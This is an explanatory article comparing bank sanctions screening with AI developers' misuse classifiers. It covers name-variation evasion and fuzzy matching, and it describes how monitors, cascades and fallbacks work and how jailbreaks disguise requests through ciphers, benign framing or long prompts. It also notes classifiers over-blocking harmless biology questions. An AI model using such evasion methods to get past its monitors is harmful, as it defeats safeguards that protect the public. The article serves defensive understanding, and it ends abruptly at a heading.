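# What sanctions evasion teaches about disguised misuse of AI systems

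## How sanctions screening and AI misuse monitoring work

Economic sanctions are restrictions that governments and the United Nations place on dealings with particular people, companies, ships or whole countries. Banks do much of the daily work of applying them, using software that compares the names of customers and payees with official lists. Companies that develop AI models similarly use automated systems, called monitors, to check users' requests and the models' answers for content that could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and to stop it.

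Sanctions screening software looks for the names of sanctioned parties, and AI misuse monitoring looks for prohibited content. In both, someone may have deliberately changed the text to avoid detection. A businessman under sanctions can open an account under a different spelling of his name, and an AI user can put a dangerous request into a cipher or present it as routine laboratory work. Banks have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers. US officials were already answering banks' questions about screening software in 2002, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its design for misuse classifiers (trained models that score content as allowed or prohibited) in February 2025. The long record of how people evade sanctions screening and how defenders respond may help predict what will happen in AI misuse monitoring.

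### Sanctions screening, from list to freeze

Screening starts with a sanctions list, an official register of the people, companies and ships that a government restricts or bans dealings with. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps several. The main one, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, holds thousands of names, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Britain used to publish two overlapping lists and now has one, as the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026* explains.

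A person or organisation on a sanctions list is called a designated person. An individual's entry can give their name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, passport details, addresses and official positions, according to the *UK financial sanctions general guidance*. This guidance comes from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the unit of the British Treasury that enforces financial sanctions.

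Sanctions apply to some companies that are not on any list. American sanctions generally cover any company in which blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more. British sanctions cover a company if a designated person controls it or holds more than half its shares or votes. Even the best software can find no match when it searches the list for such a company's name.

Screening compares the sanctions list with the bank's own records. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes customer screening from transaction screening. In customer screening, the bank checks people when they open an account and again at intervals, because their details and the list may change. In transaction screening, it checks a payment while there is still time to stop it. The software checks the sender, the recipient, the banks in between,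 any ships involved, and the free-text line where the payer states a purpose. It doesn't check amounts and dates because they aren't useful for this screening.

Sanctions screening compares one string of characters with another. A bank can require an exact match, or it can use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar the strings are in spelling, pattern or sound. The system raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen. The Wolfsberg Group concedes that no screen will find every sanctions risk, because text can be altered in too many ways without changing its meaning.

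After an alert, a trained analyst checks whether the customer is the listed party by comparing the rest of the customer's details with the rest of the list entry. Some banks require a second person to approve the decision. OFSI distinguishes a "name match" from a "target match", where the other information fits too. In one of its examples, a customer shares a name with a Syrian general who commanded troops at the start of the civil war, but the customer is 15 and was born in the UK, so this is only a name match. In another, the customer has a closely matching name, a similar date of birth and a different address. OFSI wants the bank to contact it immediately in this case, because the bank may have found a new alias that a designated person is using to get around an asset freeze. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) warns that screening software flags transactions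 with no connection to any target, and calls human intervention "critical" in reviewing alerts.

If the match is false, the bank releases the payment or continues serving the customer. It may also add the customer's name to an internal list of cleared parties so that the same false match does not keep raising alerts. If the match is true and the rules require blocking, a US bank moves the money into a separate interest-bearing account, where the designated person still owns it but cannot use it. If a transaction is prohibited but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank rejects it. The bank must report either action to OFAC within 10 business days. British rules likewise require anyone holding a designated person's funds to freeze them and report to OFSI.

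### Who must screen, and who pays for a miss

US law forbids doing business with a sanctions target or failing to block a target's property, but OFAC (2002) stated that banks have no legal requirement to use software or scan names. The prohibition applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. British sanctions similarly apply to everyone in the UK and to British nationals and companies abroad. A firm with a dozen clients might comply by knowing who they are, but a bank that processes millions of payments needs screening software.

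Strict liability gives the prohibition its force, because OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a US person who neither knew of a violation nor had reason to know of it. Most US sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 per violation in January 2025.

Britain adopted the same standard for civil penalties in 2022. Until then, OFSI had to show that a person knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching sanctions. Under the amended statute, which OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* reproduces, OFSI must disregard this requirement when it decides on a civil penalty. It must still establish the breach on the balance of probabilities. The penalty can reach £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever is greater. The defendant's knowledge still matters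 in criminal prosecutions, which carry a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

Two recent penalties illustrate the rule. In March 2026 OFSI penalised a technology company over two payments to one recipient. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026), that penalty and a related one apparently arose from the same transactions, and OFSI found no evidence of intent in either case. OFSI did not count earlier payments to the same recipient as breaches because they predated 15 June 2022, when strict liability took effect.

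A bank can owe a penalty for missing a disguised name even when the disguise was good. OFAC may treat a sound compliance programme as a mitigating factor, and it may halve the base penalty for a firm that reports its own violation. But the bank still has a reason to make its screening more sensitive and accept the extra alerts.

### AI misuse monitoring, from request to block

An AI developer starts from a written policy. Anthropic calls the version it uses for classifiers a constitution, a set of principles that define which classes of content are allowed and which are prohibited. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but prohibits recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how researchers use Claude to generate many sample requests and answers for each class. They translate the samples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known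 attacks, then train classifiers on the whole collection. The classifiers learn from these examples what prohibited content tends to look like, and they score new text accordingly instead of checking it against a list.

The first check is on the request. Classifiers screen every request to Anthropic's Fable models, the company's most capable public line as of late 2026. They check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the main targets: offensive hacking techniques, a large share of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI.

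If the request passes, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Some monitors run while the model is writing its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that track the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can cut off an unsafe answer partway. OpenAI also scans the output of certain conversations and blocks unsafe text in real time.

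Running a large classifier over all this traffic takes a lot of computing power, so developers often use a cascade, in which a lightweight check screens everything and only uncertain cases go on to a check that needs more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which the second check evaluates the answer together with the request that produced it. This reduced the computing overhead to about 1 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

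When a classifier flags a request, the system may simply block it, as Anthropic does with attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. More often on Fable, the user gets a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user that the model has changed. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, and its *Cyber Safety* warns developers that the system may reroute suspicious security work to GPT-5.2. Fallbacks have no obvious counterpart in banking, since banks do not offer suspected sanctions targets a more limited account.

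Some checks come later, such as OpenAI's automated searches across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that select content for a slower monitor that can reason about it. In some circumstances, the user is already reading the answer while that monitor works. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a combination of automated systems and human review. The switch from Fable to Opus, though, happens automatically, without an analyst reviewing the case first.

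### Why training the model to refuse is not enough

Developers build separate classifiers because jailbreaks can get past a model's own refusals. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Some bury the request in a very long prompt, and others write it in a strange style.

For the same 2025 publication, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the test is more useful for measuring the classifiers' effect than for estimating how often an ordinary attempt would have worked. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 per cent, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required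 23.7 per cent more computation, most of which the later cascade eliminated.

Separate classifiers are also easier to fix. When a new jailbreak appears, Anthropic can train a new classifier on synthetic examples that resemble it, without changing the main model.

### Errors, thresholds and universal jailbreaks

A false positive is an alert or block on someone or something harmless, as with the British teenager who has the general's name. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic's system soon stopped doing this. A false negative is a real match or real misuse that the system misses, such as when a designated person opens an account under a spelling that the software does not connect with the list. Usually nobody learns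 of it at the time.

The threshold is the score at which a screen or monitor acts. Suppose a bank sets it at 85 out of 100. A customer whose name scores 84 against a listed name goes through without review. If the bank lowers the threshold to 80, an analyst sees that customer, along with many innocent people whose names score in the low eighties.

Developers face the same choice and sometimes strongly favour one side. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It accepted a safety margin, meaning that the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, which got better at telling benign questions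 from risky ones, so a more lenient threshold alone does not explain the reduction.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most prohibited requests in a domain. Anthropic published the results of a two-month test in February 2025 in which it gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. In the company's view, someone building a weapon needs a long chain of answers, and a jailbreak that yields one commonly available fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent, adds little to what they could find in a library. The protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 therefore focused on universal jailbreaks and largely set aside narrower ones.

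### Corresponding parts

The table pairs the parts of the two systems by their place in the sequence. It does not show whether the paired parts behave alike when people try to evade them.

| Stage | Sanctions screening | AI misuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Sanctions list, with an entry for each designated person | Written policy, which classifiers learn through examples |
| What the system reads | Names in customer records and payments | Text of requests and answers, sometimes the model's internal activity |
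| The signal | Alert, when a match score reaches the threshold | Flag, when a classifier's score reaches the threshold |
| The human check | Analyst, who decides whether the match is true | Reviewer, who supplements the automatic decision |
| The result | Freeze, rejection or release | Block, fallback to a weaker model, or a normal answer |

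## How one sanctioned name comes to be written in many ways

The same person's name can differ by one letter or completely between a bank's records and a sanctions list. Several unrelated writing habits cause these differences, and a remedy for one often does not work for another.

### Kinds of variation

Spelling variation means writing the right name in the right alphabet but with different letters, as in "Krimea" for Crimea. Some variants are typing errors, and others are accepted alternatives, such as Catherine and Katherine.

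Transliteration, which means writing a name from one script in the letters of another, produces variants even when no one makes a mistake. Two clerks can write the same Cyrillic name differently in Latin letters because they follow different rules. Translation also produces variants. Britain sanctioned Evgeny Vladimirovich Manuilov, finance minister of the Russian-backed "Luhansk People's Republic". The copy of his sanctions entry in the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022) also gives his name as Yevhen Volodymyrovych Manuylov. Yevhen is the Ukrainian form of Evgeny, and no rule for transliterating the Russian name would produce it.

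Names also lose parts or change order. Russians have a patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's first name, which English-language records often omit. Arabic names can include several generations. The UN lists a Qatari man as both Ibrahim 'Isa Hajji Muhammad al-Bakr and Ibrahim al-Bakr. The guide to the official *UK Sanctions List search tool* warns that a search for an exact phrase can give a false negative, because one field puts the surname first and another usually puts the forename first.

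Company names include abbreviations for their legal form, which differ between languages. A notice from the Government of Jersey lists one Russian power-plant contractor as ZAO Interavtomatika, CJSC Interavtomatika and ZAO Interautomatica. ZAO and CJSC are the Russian and English abbreviations for a closed joint-stock company.

Look-alike characters are harder for a person to notice. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical on screen, but a computer stores them under different codes, so a simple comparison won't match two names that differ only in that letter. Someone who switches between Russian and English keyboards can mix the two by accident.

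Finally, an alias may look nothing like the listed name. Valentina Matviyenko, the speaker of Russia's upper house of parliament, also appears on the British list under her maiden name, Valentina Tyutina. The United Nations' al-Qaida sanctions entry for Sayf-al Adl includes the name Muhamad Ibrahim Makkawi. Comparing the letters in those two names won't connect them, so someone has to discover the link and record it.

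### One name, several Latin spellings

Official standards for writing Cyrillic names in Latin letters differ on some of the most common letters in Russian names. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the rules for machine-readable passports. British and American authorities on place names share a system called BGN/PCGN, and ISO 9 is an international standard for scholarly and library use.

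| Standard | Main use | Е at the start of a name | Й | Я |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Passports | E | I | IA |
| BGN/PCGN | Maps and place names | YE | Y | YA |
| ISO 9 | Scholarship and libraries | E | J | Â |

The officials who compile sanctions lists do not keep to any one of these. On the British list of 31 March 2022, the forename Евгений is written Evgeniy in the entry for Marchenko, a member of the Russian parliament, and Evgeny in the entry for Markov, another member, four places further down. The Cayman Islands Financial Reporting Authority's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) reproduces the British entry for a third man with that forename, the Wagner Group's backer Yevgeny Prigozhin. That entry gives Yevgeniy as the main spelling and Evgeny and Yevgeny as aliases. British entries from a single year therefore contain four Latin spellings of a forename that all three men wrote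 the same way in Russian.

Arabic names require even more choices from the writer, because Arabic text normally omits short vowels, which whoever writes the name in Latin letters has to supply, and several consonants have no Latin equivalent. The UN Security Council's *UNSC consolidated list of sanctions* (2026) spells the Qatari's surname al-Bakr, al-Bakar, al-Baker and Albaker. Another part of his name appears as 'Isa, 'Issa or Issa, and one version shortens Muhammad to Mohd. For a Yemeni commander, the UN Security Council (2026) gives the surname as al-Houthi in the main entry but uses the spelling Huthi in all four of his better-quality aliases.

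Nunnenkamp and Guo (2023), in *Tips For Sanctions Screening Of Non-Latin Language Entities*, attribute the variation in spelling to the lack of a universally accepted authority for transliterating Arabic names. They cite a count of at least 112 recognised spellings of the Libyan leader Moammar Qaddafi's name.

One person's name can end up with several spellings through ordinary paperwork. *Screening Non-Latin Names*, by the software vendor Sanction Scanner, points out that the passport office converts the name into Latin letters under its own country's rules, and the bank's form then records it again, often exactly as the customer typed it. Either spelling may differ from the one in the sanctions entry.

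### Several names, one Latin spelling

Transliteration also gives the same spelling to names that differ in the original script. The passport standard turns both И and Й into I, so a reader cannot always recover the Russian spelling.

Chinese names lose much more information when written in Latin letters. Pinyin, the standard system for writing Mandarin this way, records only how a syllable sounds, and identity documents generally leave out the tone marks. The surnames 张 and 章 both become Zhang, and 李 and 黎 both become Li. Different given names can also end up with the same spelling, so a bank may have many customers called Zhang Wei whose names are written differently in Chinese.

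The greater danger with a Russian or Arabic name is often that the screen finds no match, whereas even an exact match on a Chinese name in pinyin may point to the wrong person. The English name of a Chinese, Japanese or Korean company is not always a translation of its legal name, and Nunnenkamp and Guo warn that relying on it can lead a firm to vet the wrong company. They recommend taking the full legal name from an official document, such as a business licence, and also collecting the company's registration code.

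### How sanctions lists record other names

Governments try to help by publishing the variants they know about. The UK's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), publishes the British list. Its *Format guide for the UK Sanctions List* distinguishes a "primary name variation", which is another spelling of the main name, from an "alias", which is substantively different. The guide also provides fields for the name in its original script and fields to identify that script and the language.

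A bank can avoid transliteration by comparing names in their original script, but only if it holds the customer's name in that script, and most customer records contain only Latin letters. OFAC's *Release of New, Advanced Format for the Specially Designated and Blocked Persons* (2015) describes the data format that added support for other scripts to the US list in January 2015. The format also lets OFAC label and order the parts of a name by the customs of a particular culture, instead of fitting everyone into a surname and a first name. But Nunnenkamp and Guo reported in 2023 that OFAC's online search tool often omitted native-language names, so screening software that relied on the tool's data could not match them.

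The *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* explains that the UN grades aliases by how well they identify a person. A good-quality alias is sufficient for a positive identification, while a low-quality one is "probably insufficient alone". The Yemeni commander's low-quality alias is Abu-Yunus, which means "father of Yunus". A bank that raised an alert on every Abu-Yunus would stop many unconnected people.

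OFAC makes a similar distinction between strong and weak aliases. Weak ones include nicknames, noms de guerre and unusually common acronyms, according to OFAC's *Clarification on Specially Designated Nationals alias screening*. Before it issued this guidance in 2011, OFAC ran every alias on its main list through a program that looked for features likely to cause false positives:

- a short string of characters
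- digits
- common words typical of nicknames, as in "Ahmed the Tall"
- place names, as in "Ahmed the Sudanese"
- a very common prefix in a two-part name, as in "Mr. Smith"

OFAC's specialists then reviewed each alias the program had flagged and made the final decision. The agency's sample entry, for Hacene Allane, lists "Hassan the Old" among his weak aliases.

According to OFAC's *Weak Aliases*, the agency does not expect banks to screen for weak aliases, though they may use them to check a match that other information has produced. OFAC generally will not penalise a bank for processing a prohibited transaction if a weak alias was the only sanctions reference in it, the bank had no other reason to know of the violation, and the bank runs a rigorous compliance programme. OFAC lists these aliases because sanctioned people use them or are known by them. By not expecting banks to screen for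 them, it accepts that banks will miss some sanctioned people in exchange for far fewer false alerts.

The grades do not always separate nicknames from spellings. The UN entry for Sayf-al Adl lists Saif Al-'Adil and Seif al Adel as low-quality aliases, though both are other spellings of his main listed name. A bank that dropped every low-quality alias would lose these spellings and depend on fuzzy matching to match them to him.

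### The Bank of Scotland case

On 6 February 2023, a man under British sanctions used his UK passport to open a current account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* reports that the name in the passport differed from the one on the sanctions list. The forename had one character changed and one added, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one character changed. The spelling differences are common equivalents when Russian names are converted to English.

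OFSI does not name him, but Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, identifies him as Dmitry Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea. The dates and sums match those in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Sentencing* (2025). The entry's history in Lursoft's *Dmitrii Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov*, a page in a Latvian sanctions database, gives his main name on the British list at the time as Dmitry Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov. The National Crime Agency (2025) calls him Dmitrii Ovsiannikov. That spelling fits OFSI's description of the passport exactly and is the one the ICAO passport rules produce.

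The bank's sanctions screen raised no alert when he opened the account or in the next 18 days. OFSI found that this was mainly because the software did not reconcile the changed characters, and because neither the bank nor an outside supplier had added enough alternative spellings to the data. Fixing either problem might have been enough to trigger an alert.

However, a different screen at the same bank did match the name. Banks also look for politically exposed persons (PEPs), people whose public positions put them at greater risk of involvement in corruption. Lloyds used a commercial list for this screen, and on 7 February an entry on it matched the spelling in the passport and triggered an automatic alert. Lloyds did not use a commercial list for sanctions screening, and had not added this spelling, which it already held, to the data for its sanctions screen.

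Staff began reviewing the PEP alert on 20 February. A manual check of news coverage correctly identified the customer as a designated person, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed him from their lists. The EU had removed him, but Ovsyannikov was still on the UK list. He had asked the UK to remove him the day after he applied for the account. The bank had no explicit instruction to send every possible sanctions connection to a specialist team, so the account stayed open.

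Another £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February. The bank identified the customer on 24 February by investigating a related account. He had an unrestricted account because the software missed him, but all except £1,000 of the money arrived after the review had begun.

The bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39. Four payments into the account came to £76,000, and 20 out of it came to £1,383.39. OFSI first proposed a penalty of £175,000, then reduced it to £160,000 in November 2025 after considering Lloyds's response. Without a 50 per cent discount for prompt voluntary disclosure, the penalty would have been £320,000.

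OFSI treated the group's failure to use information it already had and its out-of-date sanctions training as aggravating factors. It does not require firms to buy commercial lists, but thinks it reasonable to expect firms with greater exposure to sanctions to enrich their data in some way. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises firms to ask whether their screening can handle different transliterations of a name, and to make sure that front-line staff know when and how to escalate a concern.

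The official list later included the variant spellings. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (July 2023) gives his main forename as Dmitrii and lists Ovsiannikov as an alias. Lursoft's history shows only the older spelling among the names the government replaced, which suggests that the government added the variants after the breach.

Ovsyannikov received a 40-month prison sentence in April 2025, in the first UK prosecution for breaching Russia sanctions. The National Crime Agency said that he had deliberately taken steps to get around the controls. But in their published accounts, investigators, prosecutors and OFSI do not allege that he chose the passport spelling for that purpose. The spelling of his surname varies even within his family. The BBC's *Former Putin-appointed governor jailed for breaching UK sanctions* gives his wife's name as Ovsiannikova, with the usual feminine ending, and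 his brother's as Owsjanikow.

### Apple and Amazon

Much smaller differences can cause a screen to miss a sanctioned name. On 24 February 2015, OFAC designated SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, as a significant foreign narcotics trafficker. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day and found no match.

According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later said it missed the match because its tool failed to link "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". OFAC describes the difference as one of upper and lower case, but its release also gives the list entry as "SIS D.O.O.", so the full stops may have prevented the match instead.

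Apple had other information that could have revealed the match. Its records had the same address for SIS as the sanctions list. They also included the full name of Savo Stjepanovic, SIS's director and majority owner, whom OFAC had designated on the same day. Apple did not screen him because the account listed him as an administrator, not a developer. Apple took about two years to identify SIS and agreed to pay $466,912 to settle the case. It also reconfigured its screening tool to handle capitalisation, spelling variations and the company suffixes of different countries.

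OFAC (2020) found that between 2011 and 2018, Amazon accepted orders from sanctioned people and from places under US sanctions, including Crimea. Some orders had an address in "Yalta, Krimea". Amazon's screening did not flag Yalta, a city in Crimea, or the alternative spelling "Krimea".

In several hundred instances, Amazon's screening also failed to flag the correctly spelled names and addresses of people on OFAC's list. The transactions, mostly for low-value retail goods, came to about $269,000, and Amazon agreed to pay $134,523. OFAC advised companies that rely heavily on automated screening to configure it to catch common misspellings, and suggested testing it routinely.

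### Innocent variation as cover

The regulator does not allege in any of these three cases that someone chose the variant to get past the screen. Slovenian companies ordinarily write their suffix with or without full stops, and OFAC refers to "a common alternative spelling" in the Amazon case. Most other name variation is also innocent. Millions of people have names from non-Latin scripts that another clerk could have spelled differently in Latin letters, and very few of them are under sanctions.

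This ordinary variation can provide cover for someone who wants to evade sanctions. They may not need a forged document or an invented identity, because a lawful passport may already spell their name differently from the sanctions list. The bank can't treat the different spelling as evidence of guilt, because many other people have an innocent reason for it. If it turned away every Dmitrii because a Dmitry was on the list, most of the customers it turned away would be honest.

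Some disguises are harder to explain innocently than others. A false passport has no innocent explanation, and an analyst who notices a name that mixes Cyrillic and Latin letters at least has reason to question it. The same is true of disguised requests to AI models. Many biologists ask about routine laboratory work, so a dangerous request in similar words can blend in, but few people have an ordinary reason to put a biology question into a cipher.

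## How fuzzy matching scores two names, and what a threshold costs

A bank can easily change its fuzzy-matching threshold, but whether a sanctioned person's name scores close to that threshold often depends on how the software prepares and compares names.

### Putting names in a standard form

Normalisation means rewriting text in a standard form before comparing it. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, describe a routine they built at the US Federal Reserve Board. It puts organisation names and street addresses into lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and replaces abbreviations with full words, such as "ltd" with "limited" and "rd" with "road". It makes 17 such replacements for organisation names and 37 for addresses. Changing to lower case and removing punctuation would have been enough to match the name Apple missed,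 since "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." both become "sis doo".

Without normalisation, users have to do this work themselves. An earlier version of OFAC's free public page for searching its lists required an exact match for identity numbers. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* advised users to search for each number both with and without punctuation.

Replacements can also make a match worse. "St." is short for both "street" and "saint", so a rule that always expands it to "street" turns St. Mary's Lane into Street Mary's Lane. If the sanctions list has Saint Mary's Lane, the two versions match less closely than before. Allen and Hatfield warn that avoiding such errors requires complex rules for exceptions.

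Company names benefit most from normalisation because their legal forms recur. The US list includes a Russian company as "Limited Liability Company Promlogistika", in which 23 of the 36 letters belong to the legal form. If a bank's records used the Russian abbreviation OOO instead, the two names would score poorly unless the bank's software treated the two forms as equivalent. OpenSanctions publishes a database of sanctioned people and companies, and its *More than a Technical Problem* describes a public table of such equivalents. OpenSanctions also tried to choose one standard form for every name, but gave up because many people have several equally valid names.

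### Characters that look the same

Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code, allows more than one way to store some letters. For example, "ü" can be one character or a "u" followed by a separate mark for the dots. Unicode also has compatibility forms, which are variants of ordinary characters, such as the wide Latin letters in some East Asian text and a single character for the Croatian pair "lj". Standard normalisation can convert all of these to a common form.

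It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", because that is a different letter from the Latin "a". A separate standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), or UTS 39, covers look-alikes. Its table gives each character a representative, so the Cyrillic "с" becomes a Latin "c" and "œ" becomes "oe". Software splits accented characters into letters and marks, removes invisible characters, and replaces the remaining characters using the table. Two strings are confusable if the resulting "skeletons" are identical. For example, "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its second letter is Latin or Cyrillic.

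The Consortium designed this method for identifiers such as web addresses, and it can go wrong on people's names because the table matches characters by appearance, while transliteration matches them by sound. For example, the table turns the Cyrillic "с" in Овсянников into "c", but a transliterator turns it into "s". Software therefore needs to check which scripts a name contains before choosing a method. It should use the look-alike table when a single Cyrillic letter appears in an otherwise Latin name, and usually transliteration when the name is wholly in Cyrillic. This check can fail, because someone can write a word such as "scope" entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. The Consortium also warns that its tests for look-alikes in other scripts are likely to flag many legitimate strings.

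### Scoring by letters

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits that turn one string into another, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

Levenshtein similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer string)

Ovsyannikov and Ovsiannikov each have 11 letters and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. One changed letter lowers the score much more in a short name, so Li and Lu score only 0.5.

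Jaro-Winkler similarity works differently. It starts by pairing identical letters that stand in roughly the same place in both names. For two 11-letter names, the paired letters can be up to four positions apart. If *m* is the number of pairs and *t* is half the number of paired letters that are out of order, then:

Jaro = (*m* ÷ length of first name + *m* ÷ length of second name + (*m* − *t*) ÷ *m*) ÷ 3

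William Winkler's addition raises the score of names that begin alike. If *p* is the number of opening letters they share, up to a maximum of four, then:

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × *p* × (1 − Jaro)

In Ovsyannikov and Ovsiannikov, ten letters pair up in order and the first three are the same. This gives a Jaro score of 0.94 and a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.96. Many programs would return lower scores because they work from left to right and pair each letter with the first unused match within range. They pair the "i" near the end of Ovsyannikov with the "i" that replaced the "y" in Ovsiannikov, which puts three letters out of order and lowers the Jaro-Winkler score to 0.92. Some round *t* down to a whole number and get 0.93. Banks that all use Jaro-Winkler can therefore get different scores for the same two names.

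### Scoring by sound and by word

Phonetic methods convert each name into a code for how it sounds. The best known, Soundex, keeps the first letter, drops later vowels along with H, W and Y, and replaces the other letters with digits, using the same digit for similar-sounding consonants. The software vendor GoldPoint Systems applies Soundex to both the customer's name and the sanctioned name. In the usual four-character version, Ovsyannikov and Ovsiannikov are both O125, and Dmitry and Dmitrii are both D536. But because Soundex keeps the first letter, it codes Evgeny as E125 and Yevgeny as Y125, and misses one of the most common variations in Russian names.

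Token methods split a name into words, or tokens. A token-sort comparison puts the words in alphabetical order before counting edits, so it doesn't matter whether the surname comes first. A token-set comparison finds the words that both names contain, compares that shared part with each full name and the full names with each other, and keeps the highest score. This gives "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" a perfect score against "Dmitry Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov", because the longer name contains both words. "Dmitry Vladimirovich" also gets a perfect score, although it lacks the surname and would fit many Russians.

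Other software scores each word against its closest match in the other name and averages the results. The average depends on how the software treats a word with no match. The screening vendor Salv gives the example of "Shehadeh Rafiq Deha" and "Shehadeh Rafik". The first words are identical, "Rafiq" and "Rafik" score 0.92, and "Deha" has no match. The average is 0.96 if the software ignores "Deha" and 0.64 if it counts it as zero.

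OFAC's public search page combines several of these methods. Before 2021 it compared whole names by Jaro-Winkler and separate words by both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, then returned the higher score. It averaged the word-by-word scores over the words the user typed, so an extra middle name on the list should not have lowered that average. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) reports that a third algorithm was then added. Allen and Hatfield, citing OFAC's FAQ 249, list the current methods as edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic algorithm, so the addition was evidently edit distance. Fuzzy matching applies only to the name field, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021).

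### A worked example

OFSI did not name the Bank of Scotland customer or the algorithm that missed him, so the following comparison is an illustration. It compares the older list entry, Dmitry Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov, with the spelling that fits OFSI's description of the customer's passport, Dmitrii Ovsiannikov.

Counting spaces, the list name has 32 characters, and 14 edits turn it into the passport name. The Levenshtein similarity is 0.56, far too low for an alert at any usual threshold. The score is low almost entirely because the passport omits the middle name. If the passport had used the list's spelling but still left out the middle name, the score would also have been 0.56, because removing "Vladimirovich" and a space takes 14 edits. If both names lacked the middle name, they would differ by only three edits, and the score would be 0.84.

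*Sanctions enforcement update* (2026), from the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, attributes the miss to transliteration and urges law firms to use fuzzy matching. Firms also need to know which kind they have bought, because whole-name Levenshtein, one form of fuzzy matching, would have missed this customer however carefully someone had transliterated his name.

Comparing the names word by word recovers most of the lost similarity. Dmitry and Dmitrii have a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.91, and the surnames score 0.92. The average is 0.92 if the software ignores the unmatched middle name, but 0.61 if it scores the middle name as zero.

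However, a method loose enough to match him may also match unrelated people. Suppose the bank has another customer, Dmitry Ovchinnikov, whose surname is a different, ordinary Russian one. The table compares both customers with the older list entry.

| Method | Dmitrii Ovsiannikov (listed) | Dmitry Ovchinnikov (stranger) |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein, whole name | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Jaro-Winkler, whole name | 0.85 | 0.85 |
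| Levenshtein, ignoring the middle name | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Jaro-Winkler, word by word, ignoring the middle name | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Token set | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Soundex, forename and surname | Same codes as the list | Same codes as the list |

None of these methods scores the two men far enough apart to be useful. Whole-name Jaro-Winkler even scores the stranger slightly higher than the listed man, 0.851 to 0.845. The token-set method fails on the listed man because it needs identical words, and both words of his name are different on the passport.

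Better list data separates the two customers, which a different threshold could not do. The Government of Jersey's *Annex to Notice* (2023) reproduces the British entry as amended that July, with Dmitrii Vladimirovich Ovsiannikov among the aliases. The passport name gets a perfect token-set score against that alias, while the stranger's best score against the entry is still 0.47. The alias would do little for a bank that used whole-name Levenshtein, because the missing middle name would keep the score at 0.58. On these figures, better data alone would have prevented the miss only if the bank's software could already handle a missing middle name.

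### Choosing a threshold

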